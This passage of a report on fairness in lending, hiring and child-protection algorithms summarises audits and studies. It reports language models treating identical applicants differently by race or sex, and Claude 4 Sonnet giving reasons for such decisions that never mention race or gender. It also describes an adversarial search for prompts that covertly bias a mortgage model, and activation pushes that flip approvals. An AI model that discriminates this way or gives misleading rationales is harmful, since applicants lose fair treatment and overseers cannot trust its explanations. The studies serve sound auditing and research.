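minimise the difference between groups, subject to error ≤ current model's error + τ

The lender chooses τ, the loss of accuracy it will accept. If a solver can find the smallest difference between groups for a given type of model, and the current model already matches it, no fairer model of that type exists on those data within that limit. If the solver finds a smaller difference, it also produces the alternative model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) credits Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) with pressing for practical tools that turn the legal requirement into a search lenders can run. It also proposes comparing different types of model, and demonstrates this with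 mortgage lending.

A search can also find an alternative that looks fairer only by luck. Suppose a lender trains 100 models that all have a true impact ratio of 0.80, and each measured ratio has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of the 100 will typically have a measured ratio of about 0.88, but its ratio among new applicants will still be about 0.80. The lender can guard against this by testing the chosen model on records not used in the search.

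That safeguard fails if someone has already seen all the records. A critic who knows which past borrowers defaulted can build a model flexible enough to fit them almost perfectly, then accuse the lender of having missed it. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, argue that a purely quantitative definition of an alternative is not enough and that the definition has to rely on a standard of reasonableness. They also identify mathematical and computational limits on how efficiently a firm can search, but present evidence that these limits are "weak" in a formal sense. The difficulty of finding the best possible model therefore doesn't excuse a lender from searching.

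A lender also has to decide when to stop searching. If it keeps retraining at random, the 101st model has only a 1 in 101 chance of having a smaller measured gap than all the previous ones. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) draws on the economics of search, which studies how to decide when to stop searching.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test of whether the data contradict the assumption that no alternative exists. An alternative must be at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects. Candidate 2 might not qualify, because it makes more mistakes overall.

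### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart is an American company whose software uses machine learning to approve and price personal loans for banks and investors. Some of its inputs are unusual, such as the applicant's education. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns that the education inputs could lead to discrimination, especially against communities of colour. That year the CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, also required Upstart to research less discriminatory models. Upstart and the two groups agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

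Before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores and began grouping them by graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted for colleges where at least 80 per cent of students belong to one racial group. If graduates of one of these colleges earn 10 per cent more than the average for such colleges, the model treats the college as 10 per cent above average overall.

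Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race. But Black applicants' approval rate was still less than 90 per cent of white applicants', the threshold at which the monitor looked for an alternative. The search worked like this:

1. An optimisation program chose combinations of Upstart's existing inputs, and settings for the training process, that might reduce the gap.
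2. The monitor retrained the model with each combination.
3. It measured each new model's prediction error and the approval rates of different groups.
4. It ruled out models that were meaningfully less accurate, or that created or worsened a significant gap for another protected group.

The monitor based its definition of "meaningfully less accurate" on how much the current model's own error varied. When Upstart tested the model on five portions of its data in turn, the average error had a standard error of 10 points on the company's scale. Upstart used the model despite this uncertainty, so the monitor reasoned that the company must consider performance within about 10 points of the average acceptable. The monitor therefore accepted any alternative whose average error was no more than 10 points worse than the current model's.

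| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Within the monitor's limit | Yes | No |

Both models would raise the approval rate for Black applicants, and Model 4 would bring every group to at least 90 per cent of the comparison group's rate. The public report leaves out the exact improvements for commercial reasons, so outsiders cannot compare the gain in fairness with the lost profit. The profit figures are also calculated as if the current model's predictions were exactly right, although the monitor found that that model predicted too many defaults. Upstart itself would earn more with either alternative, because it receives a fee for each loan an applicant accepts.

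The monitor had some evidence that small differences in error matter less in practice. It trained a version of the current model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on other loans from that period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The monitor was somewhat cautious about this result, partly because it had used later data to decide which inputs to remove and could not tell whether that helped or hurt the alternative. Model 2 was also as good as the current model at identifying defaulters. Upstart's error measure includes predictions of early repayment too, because investors earn less interest when a borrower repays early.

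### The dispute over accuracy

Upstart argued that the monitor's limit would reduce accuracy unacceptably. It relies on capital from banks and investors, who are very sensitive to errors in predicting default and early repayment. Its technical objection was that two models should be run on the same tests and compared on each one. Here are invented results for five portions of data, where lower is better.

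| | Portion 1 | Portion 2 | Portion 3 | Portion 4 | Portion 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 480 | 500 | 520 | 490 | 510 | 500 |
| Alternative | 485 | 505 | 524 | 495 | 516 | 505 |
| Difference | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The current model's average has a standard error of about 7 points, so a loss of 5 points is within the normal range by the monitor's method. But the alternative model is worse on every portion, and the standard error of the difference is only 0.3 points, so the loss is certain by Upstart's method.

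Upstart's method is the better way to find out whether one model is less accurate than another. But the monitor was asking whether the loss of accuracy is large enough to matter, which Upstart's method cannot show. The monitor's limit is not a very good test of that either, because it depends partly on how much testing the company does. With 15 portions of data instead of five, the limit would shrink from 10 points to about 5, although a 6-point loss would cost the business the same amount. Model 2 would still pass, but only just. A lender could avoid this problem by deciding in advance how much profit or accuracy it is prepared to lose.

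Model 2 never went into use. Upstart updated its software before the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended applying the same search to future versions. The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), says that Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations but declined to use the 10-point method or its equivalent. The monitor warned that a lender that insists on equal accuracy may rarely or never adopt a fairer model, because developers have already tuned the current one for accuracy, and that an elaborate search could then become "window-dressing".

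According to Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report*, Upstart instead offered its own method, adversarial debiasing, in which a second model looks for group differences in the first model's results and gives it feedback to reduce them. Upstart said the improvement could be substantial, but the monitor did not verify this. For approval gaps, the company planned to use this method only when a group's ratio fell below 0.80, and to keep an older search method for ratios between 0.80 and 0.90. It also proposed lower rates for disadvantaged applicants, whom it would select by neighbourhood, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups did not take part.

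The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement on how much accuracy a lender should give up. It also did not compare Upstart's model with loan officers, so it does not show whether applicants would have done better with a human lender.

### How lenders choose now

Lenders still set their own limits on how much performance to give up for a fairer model. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on interviews with people who work on lenders' fairness programmes, found that search methods varied greatly. A few participants described training thousands of candidates and choosing the fairest one whose performance was within 1 to 2 per cent of the best. By that standard, some lenders would accept a loss of performance that Upstart would refuse. Agencies have not settled how well an alternative must perform. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) lists official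 wording that ranges from requiring an "equally effective" alternative to requiring only that it serve the same purpose. One participant complained that regulators offered "no concrete, crispy, guidance". Without a common method, a lender that reports finding no alternative may only have trained very few candidates.

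## Language models that screen résumés

An employer that screens résumés with a general-purpose language model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models, usually cannot train many versions and pick the fairest, as a lender that builds its own model can. The developer trained the model on a vast amount of text with no particular job in mind, and the employer only writes an instruction and attaches the application. Researchers have therefore tested these models much as economists test human recruiters, by changing the name on an application and checking whether the answer changes.

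### How employers respond to names

In a correspondence audit, economists send employers invented applications that are equivalent except for a signal of the applicant's group, usually the name, and count the replies. Because they assign the names at random, any difference in replies beyond chance comes from the names.

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65 per cent of the time, compared with 6.45 per cent for those with Black-sounding names. This gap of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the increase in callbacks from eight extra years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent for white names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 per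 cent for Black names.

The field experiment used as a comparison for pymetrics had the same design, with about 83,000 applications. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, report that companies filling entry-level jobs contacted 25.1 per cent of applicants with white names and 23.0 per cent of those with Black names. The article's main estimate of the gap is 2.1 percentage points, or 9 per cent of the Black contact rate, though some later papers give it as 1.6 points.

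The most discriminatory fifth of employers accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women.

Both experiments stop at the first reply, so they do not measure who gets the job or at what wage. They also test the effect of a distinctive name, which many Black applicants do not have and some recruiters may not notice.

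### The same experiment on 14 models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had language models act as hiring managers. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of fictional applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. The model saw the employer, job title, location and date, along with one applicant's profile, and answered "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer that applicant a phone interview.

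Each model judged 24,024 pairs. Pairs in which both applicants get the same answer reveal no difference in treatment, so the test uses only the others. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white-named applicant gets a callback, and c the number in which only the Black-named one does. The gap is (b − c)/24,024. McNemar's test then asks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain:

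χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If names made no difference on average, this number would exceed 3.84 only about one time in 20. For GPT-3.5, b is 953 and c is 443, which gives 186. For GPT-5.4-mini, b is 871 and c is 904, which gives 0.6. The table shows seven of the 14 models. A positive gap favours white or male names, and "n.s." means the gap is not statistically significant.

| Model and year | Callback rate | Only white-named called back | Only Black-named called back | Racial gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
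|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, 2024 | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-oss-120b, 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
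| GLM-5.1, 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Only GPT-3.5 favoured white names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names (seven after correcting for the number of tests) and four had no clear gap. The evidence for a change over time is limited because GPT-3.5 was the only model from 2023.

Gao and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 had a larger racial gap than human employers, whose gap they put at 1.6 points. The published figure for human employers is 2.1 points, which is almost the same as GPT-3.5's gap. The two gaps also mean different things because GPT-3.5 accepted nearly everyone. It rejected about 10 per cent of Black-named applicants and 8 per cent of white-named ones, whereas the human employers ignored 77 and 75 per cent. Among the later models, only Llama-3.1-8B had a wider racial gap than the human employers.

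A gap in favour of Black names fails the non-discriminatory benchmark, because two people with the same qualifications get different answers. It is also a poor counterweight to discrimination elsewhere. Human discrimination varies widely between firms, but a model that favours Black names may do so wherever employers use it, including at firms whose recruiters discriminated very little. The white applicants who lose an interview may not have gained from earlier discrimination.

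A model with no overall racial gap in callbacks can still give different answers to identical applicants with different names. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 7.4 per cent of pairs, compared with 5.8 per cent for GPT-3.5, but its differences went in both directions and cancelled out. GPT-oss-120b called back so few applicants that, for more than 40 per cent of the white-named applicants it chose, it rejected the identical Black-named one. Some of these differences may be random, since a model can give different answers to the same request. Random differences would not show that the model favours a race, but an applicant's result would still depend partly on chance.

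### When the question is pay

The direction of the gap can also depend on what the employer asks the model. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated salaries for them in two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior HR expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent.

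GPT-4o-mini, one of the five, had favoured women in the callback test, but in the role of an ordinary recruiter it estimated pay $899 a year higher for the male versions. Two auditors who each ran only one of these tests would have reached opposite conclusions about which sex the model favoured.

However, the salary test changed more than the name. The male versions also contained words such as "decisive" or "technical lead", and the female ones "empathetic" or "people manager". Keita and colleagues separated the two effects by swapping the wording between male and female versions of 300 résumés. These are the results for the ordinary recruiter, as a percentage of the average salary for the female versions:

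| Model | Effect of male name, title and pronouns | Effect of male-coded wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (n.s.) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

GPT-4o-mini's salary gap therefore seems to come from the wording, so it conflicts little with the model's callback results. DeepSeek is a better example of bias that reverses between tasks. A male name, title and pronouns alone raised its salary estimates, but Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women for callbacks by 2.12 points. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, so this comparison is only suggestive.

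The effect of wording may not count as discrimination, since a technical lead might really earn more than a people manager. But if men and women tend to describe the same work differently, wording acts as a proxy for sex that remains after names and pronouns are deleted.

### Post-training

Developers build a language model in two main stages. Pre-training produces a base model that predicts text and can absorb prejudice from the text it is trained on. Post-training then uses examples and feedback to make the model follow instructions and behave as the developer wants.

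Developers mention bias when they describe post-training. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) reports that Google tuned Gemma 3 to follow safety policies that cover bias and stereotyping. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar statement from OpenAI about GPT-4. An employer cannot tell from such a general policy how the model will treat applicants.

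Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the reversal they found, but they tested only finished models. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared the base and post-trained versions of ten models. They had each model repeatedly choose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, varying one applicant's race, gender and age.

On average, post-training raised the callback rate by about 1.5 points for Black applicants and 1.1 for women. Most of the racial shift came from Gemma 3 and Granite 4, whose base versions disadvantaged Black applicants by 7.1 and 6.5 points. Post-training almost eliminated both gaps. Without these two models, the average shift was close to zero. Post-training can evidently correct a large racial bias, but it did not shift most of these models in a consistent direction.

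Post-training lowered the callback rate for older applicants by 3.6 points on average, and the rate fell in eight of the ten models. The age penalty in the post-trained versions ranged from 1.2 to 12.7 points. Kline and colleagues found a penalty of 0.6 points among human employers, but the figures are not directly comparable because the applicants in their study did not compete in pairs.

Post-training also made the models' decisions depend more on qualifications. Measures of how well an applicant's skills, degree and past jobs matched the vacancy explained 16.5 per cent of the variation in callbacks, up from 9.3 per cent. As the models' judgements of who was qualified became more similar, the share of applicants rejected by at least nine of the ten models rose from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent, a form of the repeated rejection seen with pymetrics.

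### Telling the model not to discriminate

An employer who cannot retrain a model can still add an instruction against discrimination. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another prohibited favouring or disfavouring historically disadvantaged groups and warned of legal consequences for doing either.

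These instructions worked in a simple test with a résumé and little else. The gap in interview rates between Black and white applicants was below 2 percentage points in all four open models. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black and female applicants.

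Karvonen and Marks removed the language about diversity that came from Meta's careers page, an obvious possible cause of the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size. Part of the explanation may be that the simple test was too easy to pass. The four open models accepted 86 to 95 per cent of applicants in it, so a slight preference could rarely change a decision. With the company's details, Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 87 to 40 per cent, probably because many more applicants were close to the line, where a slight preference can change the decision. If so, the instruction had never removed the preference, and the simple test had failed to reveal it.

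The gap in the Meta test disappeared when the researchers asked the three commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering. It returned when the researchers added that only the top 10 per cent of candidates should get an interview. An employer would have trouble predicting which combination of prompt details would avoid the gap.

The explanations did not reveal the problem either. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. It accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams, with the explanation that skills gained in government work were transferable. It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker and gave a lack of experience at modern technology companies as one reason. A manager who read only one of these explanations would probably have found it reasonable.

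Telling a model that it is fair-minded works no better. In the salary study, the models were also asked to play a senior HR expert with formal ethics or fairness training. When they did, the gap between male and female versions was somewhat smaller for three models and larger for the other two.

### Editing the model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop the model from using race and gender at all. A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat such a list as a point in space, and a concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in that space. The edit moves every point to a neutral position along that direction:

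1. Run the model on short invented texts about applicants from two groups, such as Black and white. At each layer, average the activations for each group, giving r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much it normally varies, then scale the whole list to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find where each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint: b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
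4. When the model reads a real résumé, replace each activation v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

The product v·u measures how far v lies along the direction u. Suppose the white average is at 4 and the Black average at 2, so the midpoint b is 3. The formula subtracts 1.5 units of u from an applicant's activation at 4.5 and adds 1.2 units to another's at 1.8, so both end up at 3. The components at right angles to u don't change. The researchers repeated this for gender and applied both edits at every layer and to every word.

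In the realistic tests, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case, and usually below 1. It also worked when the résumés had no names. The models had favoured applicants in alumni networks of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown or Emory. The edit greatly reduced this gap, even though the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction.

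The table shows possible downsides in two measures: performance on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) and the share of applicants accepted in the realistic setting.

| Model | Exam score, before | Exam score, after | Accepted, before | Accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
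| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the removal of bias. For Gemma-3 12B, that seems unlikely to explain the whole change. Even if the model had a racial gap of 11 points, the largest in the Meta test, and an equally large gender gap, lifting everyone to the level of the most favoured group would raise the average acceptance rate by only about 11 points. The average rose by 13.5 points, so the edit probably also changed some judgements unrelated to race or gender. Whether those changes were improvements is unknown, because the exam does not test hiring.

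The method also requires access to the model's activations. An employer can edit an open model that it runs itself, but must rely on the developer to edit a closed one.

### Fair answers and what lies behind them

In a preliminary study of mortgage decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann, two researchers at the Bank of England, examined whether there is anything to edit in a model whose decisions are already equal. They gave 1,500 pairs of invented applications to Gemma-3 12B, each pair differing only in whether the name sounded Black or white. The model approved 27.13 per cent of the Black-named applications and 27.27 per cent of the white-named ones, and gave the two applications different answers in only 22 pairs.

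The pairs were less alike inside the model. The average difference between their activations had a length near zero in the first layer, about 1,200 in the second-last and about 8 in the last. Even at its largest, it was only around 1 per cent of the size of the activations, and a model can encode that a name is typically Black without putting the applicant at a disadvantage.

To test whether the difference could affect decisions, the researchers did roughly the reverse of the edit described above. They multiplied the difference by up to 40 and added it to the activations for 32 approved white-named applications, pushing them in the "Black" direction. In the middle layers, the strongest push turned nearly all the approvals into refusals, though the difference is never multiplied by 40 in ordinary use. Pushing refused Black-named applications the other way was much less effective at producing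 approvals. Differences between names of the same race also had much less effect, so arbitrary disturbance of the model does not explain the result.

In a test closer to real use, the researchers had a second model look for underwriting instructions that would lower approvals for Black-named applicants without openly asking for racial bias. Four searches produced approval gaps of 28, 22, 8 and 2 points on new applications. The two largest came from instructions that told the model to take the applicant's name into account, which a careful lender could notice and forbid. The 8-point gap is more worrying because that instruction did not mention names.

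Gemma-3 12B was also among the models that favoured Black applicants in the realistic hiring tests, whereas the hidden association in the mortgage study ran against them. A model's internal bias in one task may therefore not predict the direction of its decisions in another. In Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, the pushes mainly changed decisions about Black-named applications instead. Looking inside a model can reveal that equal results are fragile, but auditors still have to test it on the actual task and instructions.

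### What an audit by name leaves out

A name-based audit cannot show whether a model picks the best candidates from a pool of people whose qualifications differ, because the two applicants in each pair are equally qualified by design. A model that chose at random or called everybody back would pass the audit.

Anzenberg and colleagues, who work for the hiring-software company Eightfold, took about 10,000 real pairings of a candidate with a job, removed names and other personal details, and asked nine language models to score each match. They then compared the scores with whether the candidate had reached a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire, which they counted as success. The language models ranked successful candidates above unsuccessful ones with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.77. Eightfold's own model, trained on hiring data, reached 0.85.

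The researchers then counted everyone at or above a model's median score as selected. The lowest impact ratio for any racial group was between 0.64 and 0.81 for the language models, and 0.96 for Eightfold's model. No model received names, so these differences must come from the rest of the résumé, through proxies for race, real differences in qualifications, or both. Some of the lowest ratios are for small groups. GPT-4o's ratio was 0.77 for Native Americans, with a margin of error of 0.07, and 0.86 for Black candidates.

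Eightfold has an interest in this comparison, and its measure of success may favour its own product. The outcomes are largely employers' decisions, so a model trained on similar decisions has an advantage in predicting them, including any that reflect prejudice. Recruiters who work with AI often see its scores before deciding, and if they did so here, the outcomes may partly repeat Eightfold's scores. A better test would track how well people perform after they are hired, including some the model would have rejected.

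## Child-protection screening and recruiting: people deciding with an algorithm's advice

As the experiment with doctors and skin-disease software showed, a fair model does not guarantee fair decisions when a person can accept or reject its advice. Suppose a model recommends 50 of 100 applicants from Group A and 50 of 100 from Group B, and is equally accurate for both. If a manager rejects five of those recommended from Group A and 20 from Group B, the selection rates become 45 and 30 per cent, an impact ratio of 0.67. Overrides can also narrow a gap if the person corrects a model whose errors disadvantage one group.

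### Overriding the tool in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, must investigate every report that a child has been abused. For other reports, mostly about neglect, county staff decide whether to send an investigator, which is called screening the report in. Since August 2016, they have used a statistical model to help them decide. The county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the model as the first of its kind in child welfare.

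The first version combined two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and the other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. Staff saw the highest score for any child in the report, on a scale from 1 to 20. A foster-care score of 18 or more made investigation the default, but supervisors could override this default and did so for 21 per cent of the children to whom it applied.

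*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the staff's decisions up to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. The county then told the researchers that some of the data were unreliable and sent a corrected set. The researchers repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

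| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data: tool alone | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| Original data: staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Original data: staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Corrected data: tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Corrected data: staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Corrected data: staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

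In both versions, the gap is more than twice as large under the tool alone as under staff who used it. Part of this difference in the corrected data could arise because following the tool alone would have meant investigating about 59 per cent of these children, whereas staff investigated 47 per cent. But a stricter cut-off would not have closed the gap. About 32.5 per cent of Black children and 20.8 per cent of white children had scores high enough to make investigation the default, a gap of 11.7 points.

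Staff overrode the tool in both directions. In the original data, they declined to investigate 22 per cent of all Black children against the tool's recommendation, and the published rates imply that they investigated another 13 per cent whom the tool had not recommended for investigation. For white children, the two kinds of override nearly cancelled out, at about 18 and 19 per cent.

Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed 13 staff to learn why they disagreed with the tool. The staff looked at the whole report, including the current allegation, and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a post by the same researchers, describes a worker who checked criminal records only for signs of drug abuse and thought a prison term from ten years ago was irrelevant. If heavier policing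 gives Black parents longer records, ignoring old offences would narrow the racial gap even if the worker wasn't thinking about race.

It is unclear whether the staff's decisions were also better. The researchers counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the child later entered foster care or someone soon reported the family again, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if neither happened. The tool was right more often in the original data, by 51.0 to 46.5 per cent, but the staff were right more often in the corrected data, by 50.4 to 48.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues therefore withdrew the claim that the tool was more accurate. The measure is also a poor way to judge the decisions, because an investigation itself makes foster care more likely.

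Until December 2017, a technical fault made the tool show staff some incorrect scores, but the researchers used the corrected ones. Some apparent overrides may therefore be cases in which staff followed the incorrect score.

### The tool's effect on the staff

Allegheny County has never let its tool decide alone, so the more practical comparison for the county is between staff with the tool and staff without it. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared the two using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool was introduced, staff investigated reports about Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports about white children. After it was introduced, that gap fell by 3.3 points. The racial gap in how often children were taken from home within three months fell by 1.7 points,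 or about half.

The change was concentrated among the highest scores, where the tool makes investigation the default. The default may have made staff more consistent, since individual screeners also came to differ less in how they treated Black and white families. The estimate assumes that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. Two of the three authors helped develop the tool. Simple before-and-after figures from the corrected data, which cover a shorter period and count children instead of reports, show a fall of only 0.7 points.

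A randomised trial avoids the problem of changes over time. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports one that ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. It randomised whether a score was available for the families of 4,681 children. The tool predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years, mostly from the family's past contact with child protection, and did not use race. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and could ignore the score, which set no default decision.

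Children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital visits for injuries, though this result was only marginally significant. A combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment also improved by 0.05 standard deviations, which was significant at the usual threshold. The teams seem to have become better at judging who needed a visit. Investigators found injuries on more of the children they visited, and the children the teams decided not to investigate later had fewer hospital visits related to harm than those in the control group. The teams did not carry out more investigations or focus on children with high scores.

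The teams' notes suggest how this happened. When teams had a score, they were more likely to mention custody, siblings, and whether a problem was new. The score summarised the family's history but left out the current allegation, so the workers may have spent less effort on piecing together the past and more on what the caller had reported.

Without the tool, teams investigated Black children with below-average scores 60 percentage points more often than other children with similar scores. With it, the rates were about the same. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Across all scores, the tool reduced investigations of Black children by 13 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by half or more, but the corrected estimates are not statistically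 significant. An earlier version of the paper reported this reduction as highly significant because of a software problem.

Both child-protection studies found smaller disparities when workers used the algorithm than when the algorithm was used alone. Cheng and colleagues credit the workers with reducing the algorithm's disparity, while Grimon and Mills credit the algorithm with reducing the workers'. These conclusions differ mainly because Cheng and colleagues compared the combination with the tool alone, and Grimon and Mills compared it with people alone. Grimon and Mills also simulated a rule that investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. The rule would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did unaided, and its gaps were wider than those of workers with the tool for every group examined, though some of the estimates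 are imprecise.

### Recruiters and a recommender system

Recruitment offers a similar three-way comparison on a much larger scale. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, employs recruiters who search a database of over 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. Names, photos and gender are hidden. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months, inferring gender from first names where candidates had not stated it.

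They use an impact ratio for women, which compares the shares of available women and men whom recruiters contacted. To measure the AI alone, they assume that Jobindex automatically contacts the top-ranked candidates, up to the number that recruiters actually contacted.

| How candidates are chosen | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
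| Recruiters who used the AI's list, then searched | 0.854 |
| – candidates taken from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| – candidates found in the later search | 0.876 |

The recruiters' own lists were clearly fairer to women than the AI's. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the AI may have learned from a period when recruiters could still see names and photos. Closer attention also seems to have helped. When recruiters worked without the AI, the ratio was 0.687 for candidates who appeared on the screen, 0.693 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.813 for those they contacted.

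The claim that people and AI together did best is less secure. Their advantage over recruiters alone is 0.041 according to the averages in the table, but 0.063 according to the article's text. Recruiters also chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed. The AI's own lists were somewhat fairer for the vacancies where recruiters used them (a ratio of 0.710) than across all vacancies (0.699), which implies a ratio of roughly 0.68 where recruiters did not use them. The lists therefore already differed by about 0.03 before recruiters selected any candidates, so the mix of jobs could explain much of the combination's lead.

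Like any impact ratio, this one does not account for qualifications. The ratios within occupations varied widely. Recruiters contacted female electricians at 0.59 times the rate of male ones, and female nurses and midwives at 0.87 times the rate of male ones, even though most CVs in that category belong to women. Jobindex does not learn who gets hired, but it records whether candidates reply with interest. Vacancies with more equal lists had a very slightly higher rate of positive replies, so there is no sign that fairness to women made the lists less useful.

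A fairer shortlist does not necessarily lead to fairer choices. Kaya and Bogers cite a 2019 experiment in which researchers balanced an AI's shortlists by gender before people chose from them. This reduced gender bias in some occupations, but the bias persisted in others where people strongly preferred one sex.

### When judges reject the advice

Courts provide the clearest evidence that overrides can make discrimination worse. Albright studied a bail reform in Kentucky that gave judges a recommended decision based on a risk score. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) summarise Albright's finding that judges were more likely to replace the recommendation with harsher conditions when the defendant was Black than when a comparable defendant was white. According to Cheng and colleagues, the judges' decisions were more unequal than both the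 recommendations alone and judges' decisions before the reform. In Allegheny County, by contrast, staff had used their discretion to spare many Black families an investigation.

Stevenson and Doleac found a more mixed pattern in Virginia, where judges received risk scores when sentencing people for serious crimes. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports that age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges departed from the advice. Judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than the advice implied. They were also lenient towards young defendants, although the tool rated them high-risk.

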